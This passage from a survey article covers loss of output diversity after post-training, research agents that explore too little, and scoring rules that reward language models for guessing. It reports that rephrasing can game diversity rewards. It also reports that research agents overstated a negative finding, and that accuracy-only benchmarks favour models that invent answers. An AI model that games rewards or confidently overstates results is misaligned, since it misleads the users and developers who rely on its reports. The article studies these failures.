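| Programs, Olmo 1B | standard | 42.0% | 36.6% | 78.6% |
| | c-Div | 30.1% | 46.1% | 76.2% |
| Programs, Llama 3.1 8B | standard | 8.8% | 39.0% | 47.8% |
| | c-Div | 8.2% | 43.4% | 51.6% |

On stories, the small Olmo model gained recall with almost no loss of precision, while Llama more than doubled its recall but lost 17 points of precision. On programs, recall is defined as a difference, so it goes up whenever the first attempt fails more often, even if the model solves no additional problems. Olmo's recall rose by 9.5 points under c-Div, yet it solved slightly fewer problems in 100 attempts. With λ-PR, its recall was even higher, at 48.1%, but its pass@100 dropped to 54.5%. Only Llama solved more problems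 than before. Training was also less stable with the new losses than with the standard one.

These losses make temperature more useful. A model that has learned to give a wide range of answers can become more precise at a lower temperature, but raising the temperature does little for a model that has learned to be narrow. On the multiplication task, models trained for recall and run at a suitable temperature gave better combinations of precision and recall than models trained for precision.

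Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly, which a right-or-wrong score does not do. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time, each with a quality score of 1. Eight use a river, one a thief and one a weaver. The reward for each could be its quality multiplied by the share of the other nine that use a different image. Each river metaphor would get 2/9, and the thief and the weaver would each get 1. Training would favour the rarer images until they were no longer rare. A nonsensical metaphor would get no reward for being different, because its quality score would be zero. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a similar reward, with a trained model deciding which responses have the same meaning. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to preference pairs, choosing rare, good responses as preferred and common,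 poor ones as rejected. Both methods depend on how well they judge whether responses differ. If two phrasings of the river metaphor count as different ideas, the model can raise its reward by rephrasing.

Some newer methods train the model to respond to a control that a program can set to get a different kind of answer each time. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tie different ways of answering to special tokens in the prompt. *PRISM* (2026) trains a similar control and uses it during reinforcement learning, where a model learns little from repeatedly trying the same solution. On mathematics and code, it kept the attempts varied during training and avoided the collapse that followed ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

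### Keeping the variety of pretraining

The most expensive remedy starts before post-training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning on examples teaches two things at once. It teaches the model how to write a good response on a given subject, which is the purpose, and it also teaches which subjects, characters and settings to choose. The examples contain a much narrower range of those choices than the pretraining text does. Their method separates the two in three steps:

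1. During pretraining, a language model labels each passage with short tags for its topic, people, place and so on. The new model learns to write the tags first and the passage after them.
2. During fine-tuning, each example response also has tags, but the training ignores errors in predicting them. The model learns to write good responses for given tags without learning to prefer the tags in the examples.
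3. When a user sends a prompt, the model generates tags, then a response that follows them. The user sees only the response.

Asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", the model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote about a young girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. With the new method, the model generated the tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein" and then wrote about a young woman named Amira. The table shows the variety of the stories, measured as entropy averaged over eight attributes, including the main character, the place and the genre.

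| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the annotated models' average score was within about 1.4 points of the ordinary models', sometimes higher and sometimes lower. A judge model also rated their stories as more varied at the same level of quality. The main drawback is that the developer has to annotate the pretraining text and pretrain on it. When Springer and colleagues added the tags only during fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared. They trained on 12 to 50 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method works in a frontier model or still works after the preference training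 and reinforcement learning that would follow. The tags also suit stories better than other tasks. For mathematics, they would have to identify a proof strategy, which Springer and colleagues leave to future work.

A developer who won't repeat pretraining can still use a wider range of fine-tuning examples. Karouzos and colleagues advise against taking all the examples from one or two models when variety matters. They expect that using more sources would slow the loss of variety but might not leave the model with more variety in the end.

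### Whether prompting can make up for training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the model. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the latter and present their prompting experiment as counterevidence. The studies changed different things and measured different results:

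| Study | What it changed | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | suppressed the written reasoning | distance between final answers | little change on most tasks |
| Jiang and colleagues | min-p sampling | similarity of answers | slightly less extreme repetition |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | five rewordings | spread of embeddings, number of ideas | wider spread, no clear rise in ideas |
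| Zhang and colleagues | several answers per call, with probabilities | diversity and quality of creative writing | about two-thirds of the base model's diversity |
| Springer and colleagues | brainstorming first, or several stories per call | variety of story attributes | higher, but still below the base model |

Neither of the first two studies tried a prompt that asks for variety. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning to see whether it caused the narrowing, and they varied the temperature only for the base model. Neither test shows that other changes at inference would fail. Jiang and colleagues tested min-p, a sampling rule whose benefit is in doubt. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, which found no advantage over older rules in quality, diversity or the balance between them.

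Prompting can therefore help, but it has not restored all the variety of a base model in any of these studies. In tests by Springer and colleagues on Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, writing several stories in one context helped more than brainstorming, but both left a clear gap with the base models. For most prompting methods, the gap was wider for larger models, because larger base models were more varied and larger assistants less so. Users who ask a plain question don't benefit from prompting methods unless the provider rewrites the question or adds to the system prompt.

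It is unknown how much of the remaining gap matters, because some of a base model's variety consists of errors and bad stories. Olmo 3 would be a good model for testing this. Researchers could give Instruct and its base model problems with several correct solutions, ask Instruct for several different solutions in one response, and compare only the correct ones. If Instruct then matched the base model, its default behaviour would be the cause of the loss on those tasks, and a better prompt could correct it. If Instruct fell short even after many requests, some solutions would be out of practical reach, and only a change in training could bring them back.

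## Running agents on research and other tasks that need exploration

An agent sees results only for the options it tries. If it drops a good option too early, it collects no more evidence about that option, so nothing corrects the mistake.

### A choice between two options

Choosing repeatedly between two options is the simplest version of this problem. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model receives 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, and passes each to one of two helpers. Helper A answers correctly 60% of the time and helper B 50%. The model isn't told these rates, but before each choice it is shown how often it has asked each helper and how many of that helper's answers were right.

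Always following the better record is a poor strategy. Suppose the model asks each helper once, and A happens to be wrong and B right, which will occur in 20% of runs (0.4 × 0.5). A's record is now 0%, and B's can never fall that low, so the model would ask B all 48 remaining questions. A standard method called UCB, for upper confidence bound, avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It picks the helper with the higher score, where

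score = success rate + √(ln t / n)

Here t is the round number and n is how many times UCB has asked that helper. Suppose that by round 20, A has answered 9 of 15 questions correctly and B 1 of 4. A's score is 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 and B's is 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12, so UCB asks B again despite its worse record. If B gets this one wrong too, its score drops to 0.98 and UCB asks A next. The bonus shrinks as trials accumulate, so UCB gradually settles on the better helper but still checks the other occasionally.

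No method gets this right every time. Even after 25 questions to each helper, B would tie or beat A in about 28% of runs, so we should judge a method by how it performs over many runs.

Choi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 30 times each. UCB usually sent most of the questions to A and some to B. In each run, the language models tended to send nearly all the questions to one helper. They settled on a helper within a few rounds and often stayed with the worse one, although the prompt included a reminder that a helper with few trials might deserve more. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two. Qwen often gave A nearly every question even when A was right only 10% of the time.

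Sending every question to A gives the best expected score, so favoring one helper is not a fault in itself. But a few early results determine which helper the model settles on. In a follow-up test with success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen mostly chose the worse helper during the last ten rounds in half of the runs, which is no better than picking a helper by coin toss and never switching.

Models showed the same habit when choosing which other model to consult on harder questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. The other two models available were also small, and Qwen may have been the best of the three, but three interactions with the others were hardly enough for GPT-5 to find that out. In another test, each of ten agents held one passage of background text, and a different agent had the useful passage for each new question.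 Agents that chose which one to ask by reasoning about past results did worse than agents that chose at random.

### How much of an environment agents see

Most environments offer far more than two options. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agents had no task except to explore for up to 100 steps. The researchers had listed the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should find, and measured coverage as the share of this list that an agent discovered. They then gave each agent's notes to a second agent, always Qwen3-4B, which had to complete tasks in the same world. The last column shows how much the notes raised or lowered the second agent's success rate, in percentage points.

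| Explorer | Coverage | Effect of its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training Qwen3-4B on tasks with RL raised its success rate from 23.4% to 73.9% but reduced its coverage by a third. Some of that loss comes from stopping early, which a reward for finishing tasks encourages. Qwen2.5-7B took 37 to 63 steps, depending on the world, before this training and 7 to 12 after it. Stopping early can't explain all of the loss, because in the household world the trained Qwen3-4B took more steps than before, 36 instead of 19, and still saw slightly less.

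Claude Opus 4.5's behavior in the test shows that a language model can explore thoroughly when it has nothing else to do, but the test did not measure whether it would explore as well with a deadline and a goal.

Training can also reward exploration directly. Ye and colleagues added one exploration run, rewarded for coverage, for every five task runs. Even when the agent had no separate time to explore, Qwen3-4B's success rate reached 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions dropped from 63% to 25%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20%. The method needs a list of things to discover, which is easy to write for a simulated household but much harder for a research question.

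### Two attempts at open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table have shifted away from the kind of data a prediction model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit and access to GPUs for each question. The original authors then graded the papers it wrote as conference reviewers would, on a scale of 1 to 6. They gave the first a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

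The experts thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But in the personas project, the agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods and stopped exploring after five. A quick test of the first method had given some positive results, and it ignored the other two. In the project on shifted data, the agent tried six approaches to building a detector and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, and used them to argue that no such detector could exist. One expert called this conclusion "a huge leap".

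One agent committed to a direction after a quick success and the other after quick failures, and both relied on tests that were too small. If a quick test detects a real effect 30% of the time, an agent that drops a direction after one failed test will discard 70% of the directions that would have worked. If it dropped a direction only after three independent tests had failed, it would discard 34%. The agents worked mostly with small, hand-picked or synthetic data, so low detection rates are plausible. They could have run larger tests, because each run ended with more than half of its API budget unspent.

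The agents' own review tool rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for other approaches. The automated reviews mentioned many of the faults that the experts considered most serious, but listed them among numerous minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. Rating the severity of each issue, as Anthropic recommends for code review, might have helped.

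The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness, Codex. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying one hypothesis after another, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were still too small. Trying more ideas therefore doesn't solve the problem if none of them is tested properly.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The instructions required a paper, so the agent could not simply report that it had found nothing, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative claim. A fault in the harness reset the agent's context 14 times in one project and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this affected the outcome, because the two runs failed in much the same way despite the different number of resets. They disclose that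 some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

### Staying near the last success

In a longer study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks as it tried to improve an unusual design for an image-recognition network. The agent proposed about 100 changes, tested them one at a time and logged each one. It added the changes that raised accuracy to the current best design, called the champion, and discarded the rest.

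On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The very first change brought four-fifths of that gain. Progress soon slowed:

| Proposals | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |

During the long third stretch, the agent kept adjusting settings and did not recognise that there was little left to gain from doing so. The researchers then gave it access to the literature, permission to rewrite the code and instructions to look for new mechanisms. The share of proposals that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. The average gain per accepted change did not rise, even leaving out the first big success, but the new kinds of change improved the design beyond its earlier limit.

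The agent mostly proposed changes close to its latest success, which Safdar and Saadeldin call success-chasing. Near the end, on the much larger ImageNet collection, it found a modification that added 0.26 points. Its next five proposals were variations on that modification, and all failed. In its notes from this stretch, the agent called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. It never returned to a design it had discarded, and it left some directions in its original brief untried, such as learning from a larger network.

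The researchers ask how much their own rules contributed to this. The agent kept a change only if it improved on the single best design so far. This is hill-climbing, and it can't reach a better design if that means accepting a worse one first. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and another by 0.2, but the two together raise it by 1 point. The agent would discard each change and never try them together. The rules also gave the agent no way to develop two designs in parallel.

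Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the caution to these rules and some of it to the model. After a bold proposal failed, the agent made only small ones for several turns, though the rules allowed another bold attempt. It also kept returning to the same well-known papers. The researchers based this judgement on one run and did not compare it with runs under different rules. The agents in the two NeurIPS projects also committed early, even though they had no such rule and had the tools to start over. The keep-or-discard rule is therefore less likely to be the main cause everywhere, although it would certainly reinforce the habit.

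### Intending to explore

An agent might fail to explore because it prefers safe choices or because it is bad at finding informative ones. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these causes. Five models chose experiments from seven datasets, covering proteins, chemical reactions and materials, in which the results were already known. In one dataset, a model could test 100 of about 159,000 protein variants, in ten batches of ten. Statistical methods for such problems estimate a value and an uncertainty for every untested candidate, and some add the two together, much as UCB does.

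The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. A judge model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. Higher ratings were not associated with choosing candidates that were rarer or less like those already tested, and were only weakly associated with wider coverage. The models mostly chose candidates close to ones already in their context. Only one statistical method, which changes a single component of the best candidate so far, stayed closer.

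Akke and colleagues conclude that the models are inclined to explore but unable to. The models' choices correlated at 0.76 with their stated beliefs about which components were promising, so the reasoning had some bearing on the choices. An explicit instruction to explore changed none of the exploration measures. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates closed roughly half the gap between the models and the statistical methods that seek out uncertainty.

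When the researchers removed past results from the prompt and left them available only through the tool, the agents explored about as much as a standard statistical method, and their choices followed their intentions more closely. This suggests that seeing old candidates keeps a model's new choices close to them. However, an agent relies more on the tool when the prompt omits past results, so the tool may account for part of the added exploration. The effect on results was mixed, and searching close to known successes probably helps on some datasets.

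Old candidates in the context can't be the whole explanation, because the models choosing between two helpers saw only counts and still settled too soon. Overreaction to early results could explain both cases. Akke and colleagues measured how far the models' beliefs moved after each batch of results and found that they moved further than the evidence justified. The first batch moved them about three times as much as later ones.

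Sampling at a higher temperature makes an agent's choices more random, but not necessarily more informative. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) distinguish this randomness from curiosity. A curious agent, in their sense, predicts how its environment will respond, chooses actions that should improve its predictions, and carries what it learns forward. Suppose an agent thinks two hypotheses equally likely. Experiment X succeeds 80% of the time under both, so its result can't favour either. Experiment Y succeeds 90% of the time under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second. If Y succeeds, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 82%, and if Y fails, it falls to 11%. An agent that chose between X and Y at random would run X about half the time and learn nothing from it about which hypothesis is right.

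The paper argues that current agents explore only by varying what they sample, because their weights stay fixed while they work. This may be an overstatement, since a model can also revise its predictions by reading new results in its context. The paper leaves open how much this kind of learning can achieve and reports no experiments on it. The biochemical results suggest that current models revise their beliefs this way, but too sharply.

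### Novelty without better results

Agents can depart further from existing human solutions than top human competitors do. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared agents with human competitors in ten machine-learning contests. For each agent solution, they retrieved the most similar of the hundreds or thousands of public human solutions, and GPT-5 rated the difference between the two on a scale from 0 to 4. An agent based on GPT-5 averaged 1.42, while gold-medal humans averaged 0.74. An agent based on Qwen3-32B had about the same difference rating as the gold medallists. However, only about 21% of the GPT-5 agent's runs reached medal level.

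The comparison probably favours the agents on novelty, because the medal-winning solutions came from people who submitted after a contest had closed and could study everyone else's work. Irrelevant solutions also score high on the novelty scale, with those written for a different contest averaging 2.39. But among the medal winners, the more successful solutions were also more novel, with silver scoring 0.52 and bronze 0.29.

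An agent can produce ideas that are highly novel compared with people's and still settle on one early. Bhushan and colleagues also rated how much each attempt differed from the agent's own earlier ones, and this difference declined during every kind of run. The share of one Qwen agent's reasoning devoted to fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% early on to 25% by the end. In a contest on cassava leaf diseases, the GPT-5 agent found a highly unusual method by its fourth attempt and spent the rest of the run refining it, with almost no gain in accuracy.

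Human competitors also explored less as they went on, though more gradually. Some decline is sensible, because refining a good method helps only if there is enough time left to do it. Changes in novelty did not predict improvement from one attempt to the next for either agents or people, so pushing an agent to be more unusual would not by itself raise its score.

An agent can also commit to an answer too readily. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave models data on four to seven variables and asked which variables directly influence which others. The models could set a variable to a chosen value and observe the effect, but only a few times. The table shows the precision and recall of the directed links they submitted. In the rows marked "with tests", the model could also run standard statistical tests.

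| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tests | 46.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with tests | 48.0% | 13.3% |
| Random guess | 35.0% | 25.0% |

Deb and colleagues say the models over-commit, meaning they state link directions that the evidence does not support. Without the statistical tests, the models were about as precise as random guesses, which scored well because the true networks had many links. GPT-5.4's problem was probably poor judgement about which links to submit, more than the number it submitted. Dividing its recall by its precision suggests that it submitted roughly as many directed links as the classical algorithm but got far fewer right.

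The statistical tests made the models more cautious, which raised their precision and lowered their recall. The models ran more tests, intervened less and submitted fewer directed links. Interventions did not reliably help either. Sonnet's F1 score was 36% when it only observed the data and 32% when it could also intervene. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 48 small problems, but running more experiments won't help a model that draws the wrong conclusions from them.

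### Where a program can check the results

AI has had its clearest research successes on problems where a program or a proof can check the answer. In August 2026, as Bhushan and colleagues note, OpenAI announced that an internal model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Kirgis and colleagues list other successes on tasks that can be scored automatically. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for algorithms by proposing programs and keeping the ones that test well, has improved on known results in mathematics and computing. Other agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at the alignment research problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

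When a program can check attempts quickly and reliably, the system can put recall first, as in code review, because failed attempts do little harm. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success, which the program can then pick out. Pass@k measures this chance for k attempts. A person who spent ten minutes checking each of the 3,000 attempts would need 500 hours.

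An automatic score isn't enough to make an agent explore. The agent that designed image networks received a score after every experiment and still kept trying variations of its last success. Its typical experiment took about two and a half hours, so it could test only about 100 ideas in ten weeks. The competition agents also received scores, but each run allowed at most ten complete attempts. When an agent can make so few attempts, choosing what to try matters much more.

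Open-ended research usually has no such check. An AI reviewer might provide one, and the reviewers in the NeurIPS projects rejected the weak papers. But Kirgis and colleagues had no good papers to test the reviewers on, so they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. Both agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient reviewing tool, which recommended accepting early drafts.

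Much of the work in a research project can be checked even when its conclusion can't. The same agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. An operator can already delegate this work while still deciding which research directions to pursue.

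### What an operator can do

Asking an agent to explore is the easiest remedy but the least effective. Such requests failed with the two helpers and in the biochemical experiments. The image-network agent also had written instructions to propose bold structural changes during its last phase, but it still made the five variations on its latest success.

Letting a program calculate which options are worth trying works better. In the follow-up test by Choi and colleagues, Qwen ended on the worse helper in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt reduced this only to 23%, because the model often applied it incorrectly. When an external calculator supplied the scores and the model only had to choose, it never ended on the worse helper. This is the strongest evidence for any remedy here, but it comes from one small model and two options with clear numerical results.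 The same approach should help with choices such as which of five known methods to test next, but it can't suggest a method that nobody has listed.

Kirgis and colleagues tested a minimum exploration budget after their agents committed too early in trial runs. An agent could not start writing its paper for 48 hours unless another agent judged that it had explored enough. Both research agents still settled too soon. A budget is weak if another model can waive it, and hours are a poor unit because an agent can run through several ideas in one hour. It would make more sense for the harness to require a set number of directions and a minimum amount of data for each, though none of these studies tried that.

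Giving agents a set number of steps to explore before acting has produced mixed results. In tests by Ye and colleagues, exploring first helped when a strong model did the exploring or when training had rewarded exploration. Notes from weak explorers, or from only ten steps of exploration, made the agent that received them perform slightly worse. Operators should check that an exploration phase improves the final result before requiring one.

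**Separate branches.** Safdar and Saadeldin propose developing several designs in parallel and giving each a share of the experiments, but they did not test this. Bhushan and colleagues ran the closest test and found little benefit. They compared a search that always extends the best solution with a tree search and an evolutionary search, which both maintain several solutions. Within a few attempts, all three were similar in novelty and performance. The comparison covered only three contests and one model, Qwen3-32B, and the branches shared the same surrounding program.

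Branches might differ more if each started with a different assigned direction and without the others' results. The biochemical study supports hiding the results, since agents that couldn't see past candidates moved further from them. Assigning directions matters because separate runs from the same prompt tend to make the same first choice. The operator's program should start the branches, because agents may not do it even when they can. Those in the NeurIPS projects rarely handed the question to fresh subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches.

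**A list of untried directions.** The image-network agent used a fixed template to log the reason for each change and its result. When the researchers briefly dropped the template to save tokens, they saw the agent's decisions get worse, though they give no figures. The log covered what the agent had already tried, and nobody in these studies tested a separate list of untried directions. A list alone may not be enough, judging by the agent's brief, which named several such directions. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest making every k-th proposal use a mechanism the agent has not tried before. If the harness picked that proposal from the list, the agent could not substitute another small variation.

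None of the studies tested a rule for abandoning a line of inquiry after a set number of failures. The right number depends on how often a good line succeeds. If a productive line yields an improvement in one test out of five, it will still fail five times in a row 33% of the time and ten times in a row 11% of the time. A limit of five would therefore discard a third of the productive lines, while a limit of ten would spend twice as many tests on each dead end. When experiments are expensive, the operator may have to accept the lower limit and list the abandoned lines to retry later.

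The rule should also count a failure only if the test was large enough to detect a useful effect. The agent studying shifted data gave up on six approaches after tests that were too small to rule them out. The harness should enforce the rule, because the agents in both NeurIPS projects had ample reason to start again after fifteen rejections and neither did.

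## Scoring answers so that the wanted behaviour pays

A rule in the harness has to work against habits the model acquired in training. The choice of score helps to form those habits, because developers train models to raise certain scores and use other scores to decide which model to release. For most scores, we can work out what a model would do if it maximised only that score.

### What each score rewards

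Accuracy on short factual questions gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0. The model therefore maximises its expected score by always guessing, even when p is 0.01.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining still scores 0, the expected score of an answer is

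p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for a guess is positive only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and one with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should give only the second.

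In an open-ended answer, the model also chooses how many statements to make. Suppose a subject has eight valid points, and a model has ten different candidate statements. The first has a probability of 0.95 of being valid and the second 0.9, and from there the probability drops by 0.1 with each statement, down to 0.1 for the tenth. Precision is highest if the model makes only the first statement, because every later one lowers the average probability. Adding a statement never lowers recall, so a model that maximised recall would make all ten.

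F1 leads to something in between. If the model makes n statements, of which C are correct on average, and there are N valid points, then precision is C/n, recall is C/N and

F1 = 2C / (n + N)

One more statement with probability p changes this to 2(C + p)/(n + 1 + N). The new value is higher when p × (n + N) > C, which means

p > C / (n + N) = F1 / 2

A statement is therefore worth adding when its probability exceeds half the current F1. After six statements in the example, F1 is 0.636 and the threshold is 0.318. The seventh statement has a probability of 0.4, so adding it raises F1 to 0.647. The eighth has a probability of 0.3, which is below the new threshold of 0.323, so the model should stop at seven.

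| Score to maximise | Statements | Expected precision | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 95% | 12% |
| Points, minus 3 per error | 3 | 88% | 33% |
| Points, minus 1 per error | 5 | 79% | 49% |
| F1 | 7 | 69% | 61% |
| Recall | 10 | 55% | 68% |

The same model, with the same knowledge, could have a precision of 95% or 55% depending on the score.

F1's threshold is half the current score, so it can't exceed 0.5, and a model can raise its expected score by adding statements that are more likely to be wrong than right. The threshold is lowest for the weakest models. If a model's F1 is 0.2, it gains from any statement with more than a 10% chance of being valid. A threshold based on the consequences of errors, as in code review, doesn't depend on how good the rest of the answer is. For a general β, the F-score's threshold is F/(1 + β²), so setting β to 0.5 raises it from half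 to four-fifths of the current score.

### Why benchmarks reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the field's tests score answers in the same way as the accuracy score above. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that saying "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts.

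If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when uncertain and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will have higher accuracy. A developer who chooses between them by accuracy will therefore release the model that makes up more answers. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for hallucinations, or confidently stated falsehoods, won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

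OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* summarises research that traces the origin of hallucinations to pretraining. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to abstain on these, but scoring by accuracy discourages abstaining. As the summary points out, hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but abstaining adds nothing to recall.

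Kalai and colleagues propose adding to each question an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, along with the penalty for a mistake. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some national exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model will do best when it is low and a cautious model when it is high. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets a single model adjust and do best at every level.

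A later version of the work tested this idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, used a simple method for reducing hallucinations. Each model answered a question twice and abstained unless the two answers agreed. Under ordinary accuracy, the method looked harmful, because it lowered accuracy as well as errors. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score for all four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (At a penalty of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

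Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not nearly enough.

The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can discourage a developer from adopting a useful method. It doesn't show that training on a penalty would teach a model when to abstain, because the penalty rewards good estimates of p but doesn't produce them. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried such training on Qwen3-14B, an open model, using reinforcement learning with a reward that made answering worthwhile only above a stated threshold. None of the four variants produced consistent gains.

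A separate selector, trained to predict whether each answer was right, worked better. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it released answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's confidence. Errors among the released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on a second set, NQ-Open, the selector still scored below a system that always abstains. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions per run, so longer training might succeed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results from a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without greatly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

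Most popular benchmarks still grade answers only as right or wrong, according to a 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues. They cite one recent exception, a "net score" that adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They prefer this to accuracy but point out that no single penalty suits every use, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Users also seldom state a penalty, and a model that learns to abstain sensibly when the prompt contains a scoring rule could still guess when it doesn't.

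### Short questions and long answers

One score can push a model to guess and another can push the same model to be cautious, depending on how each counts omissions. In a test of short questions, the examiner decides how many questions there are, and each blank counts as a failure. When a grader scores a long answer for precision, the model decides how many statements to make, and the ones it leaves out don't count. If an examiner turned the ten candidate statements above into ten questions, a model scored on accuracy would do best to answer all of them, whereas in an essay graded for precision it would do best to write down only one.

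A grader who marks a whole answer wrong if it contains any falsehood favours short answers even more strongly. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with ten statements is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 50 statements only 8% of the time. Kalai and colleagues (2025) mention this rule as a way to fit biographies and other long answers into their theory, but add that counting the errors would be natural.

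A training method called FAITH produced a model that guessed on short questions and wrote almost nothing when a longer answer was needed. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five methods for improving factuality by applying each to Llama 3.1 8B. The model trained with FAITH answered all 1,000 SimpleQA questions and got 95% of them wrong. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for information that need longer answers, its responses contained an average of 0.1 checkable claims, compared with 29.4 before this training. The scoring was only part of the cause, because the training examples were also short answers. The reward accepted any response that formed part of the reference answer, so one word could be enough.

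The SimpleQA results also show how much a penalty can change a ranking. The last column below applies a penalty of 1 to the published figures.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Declined | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answered | Points per 1,000 questions |
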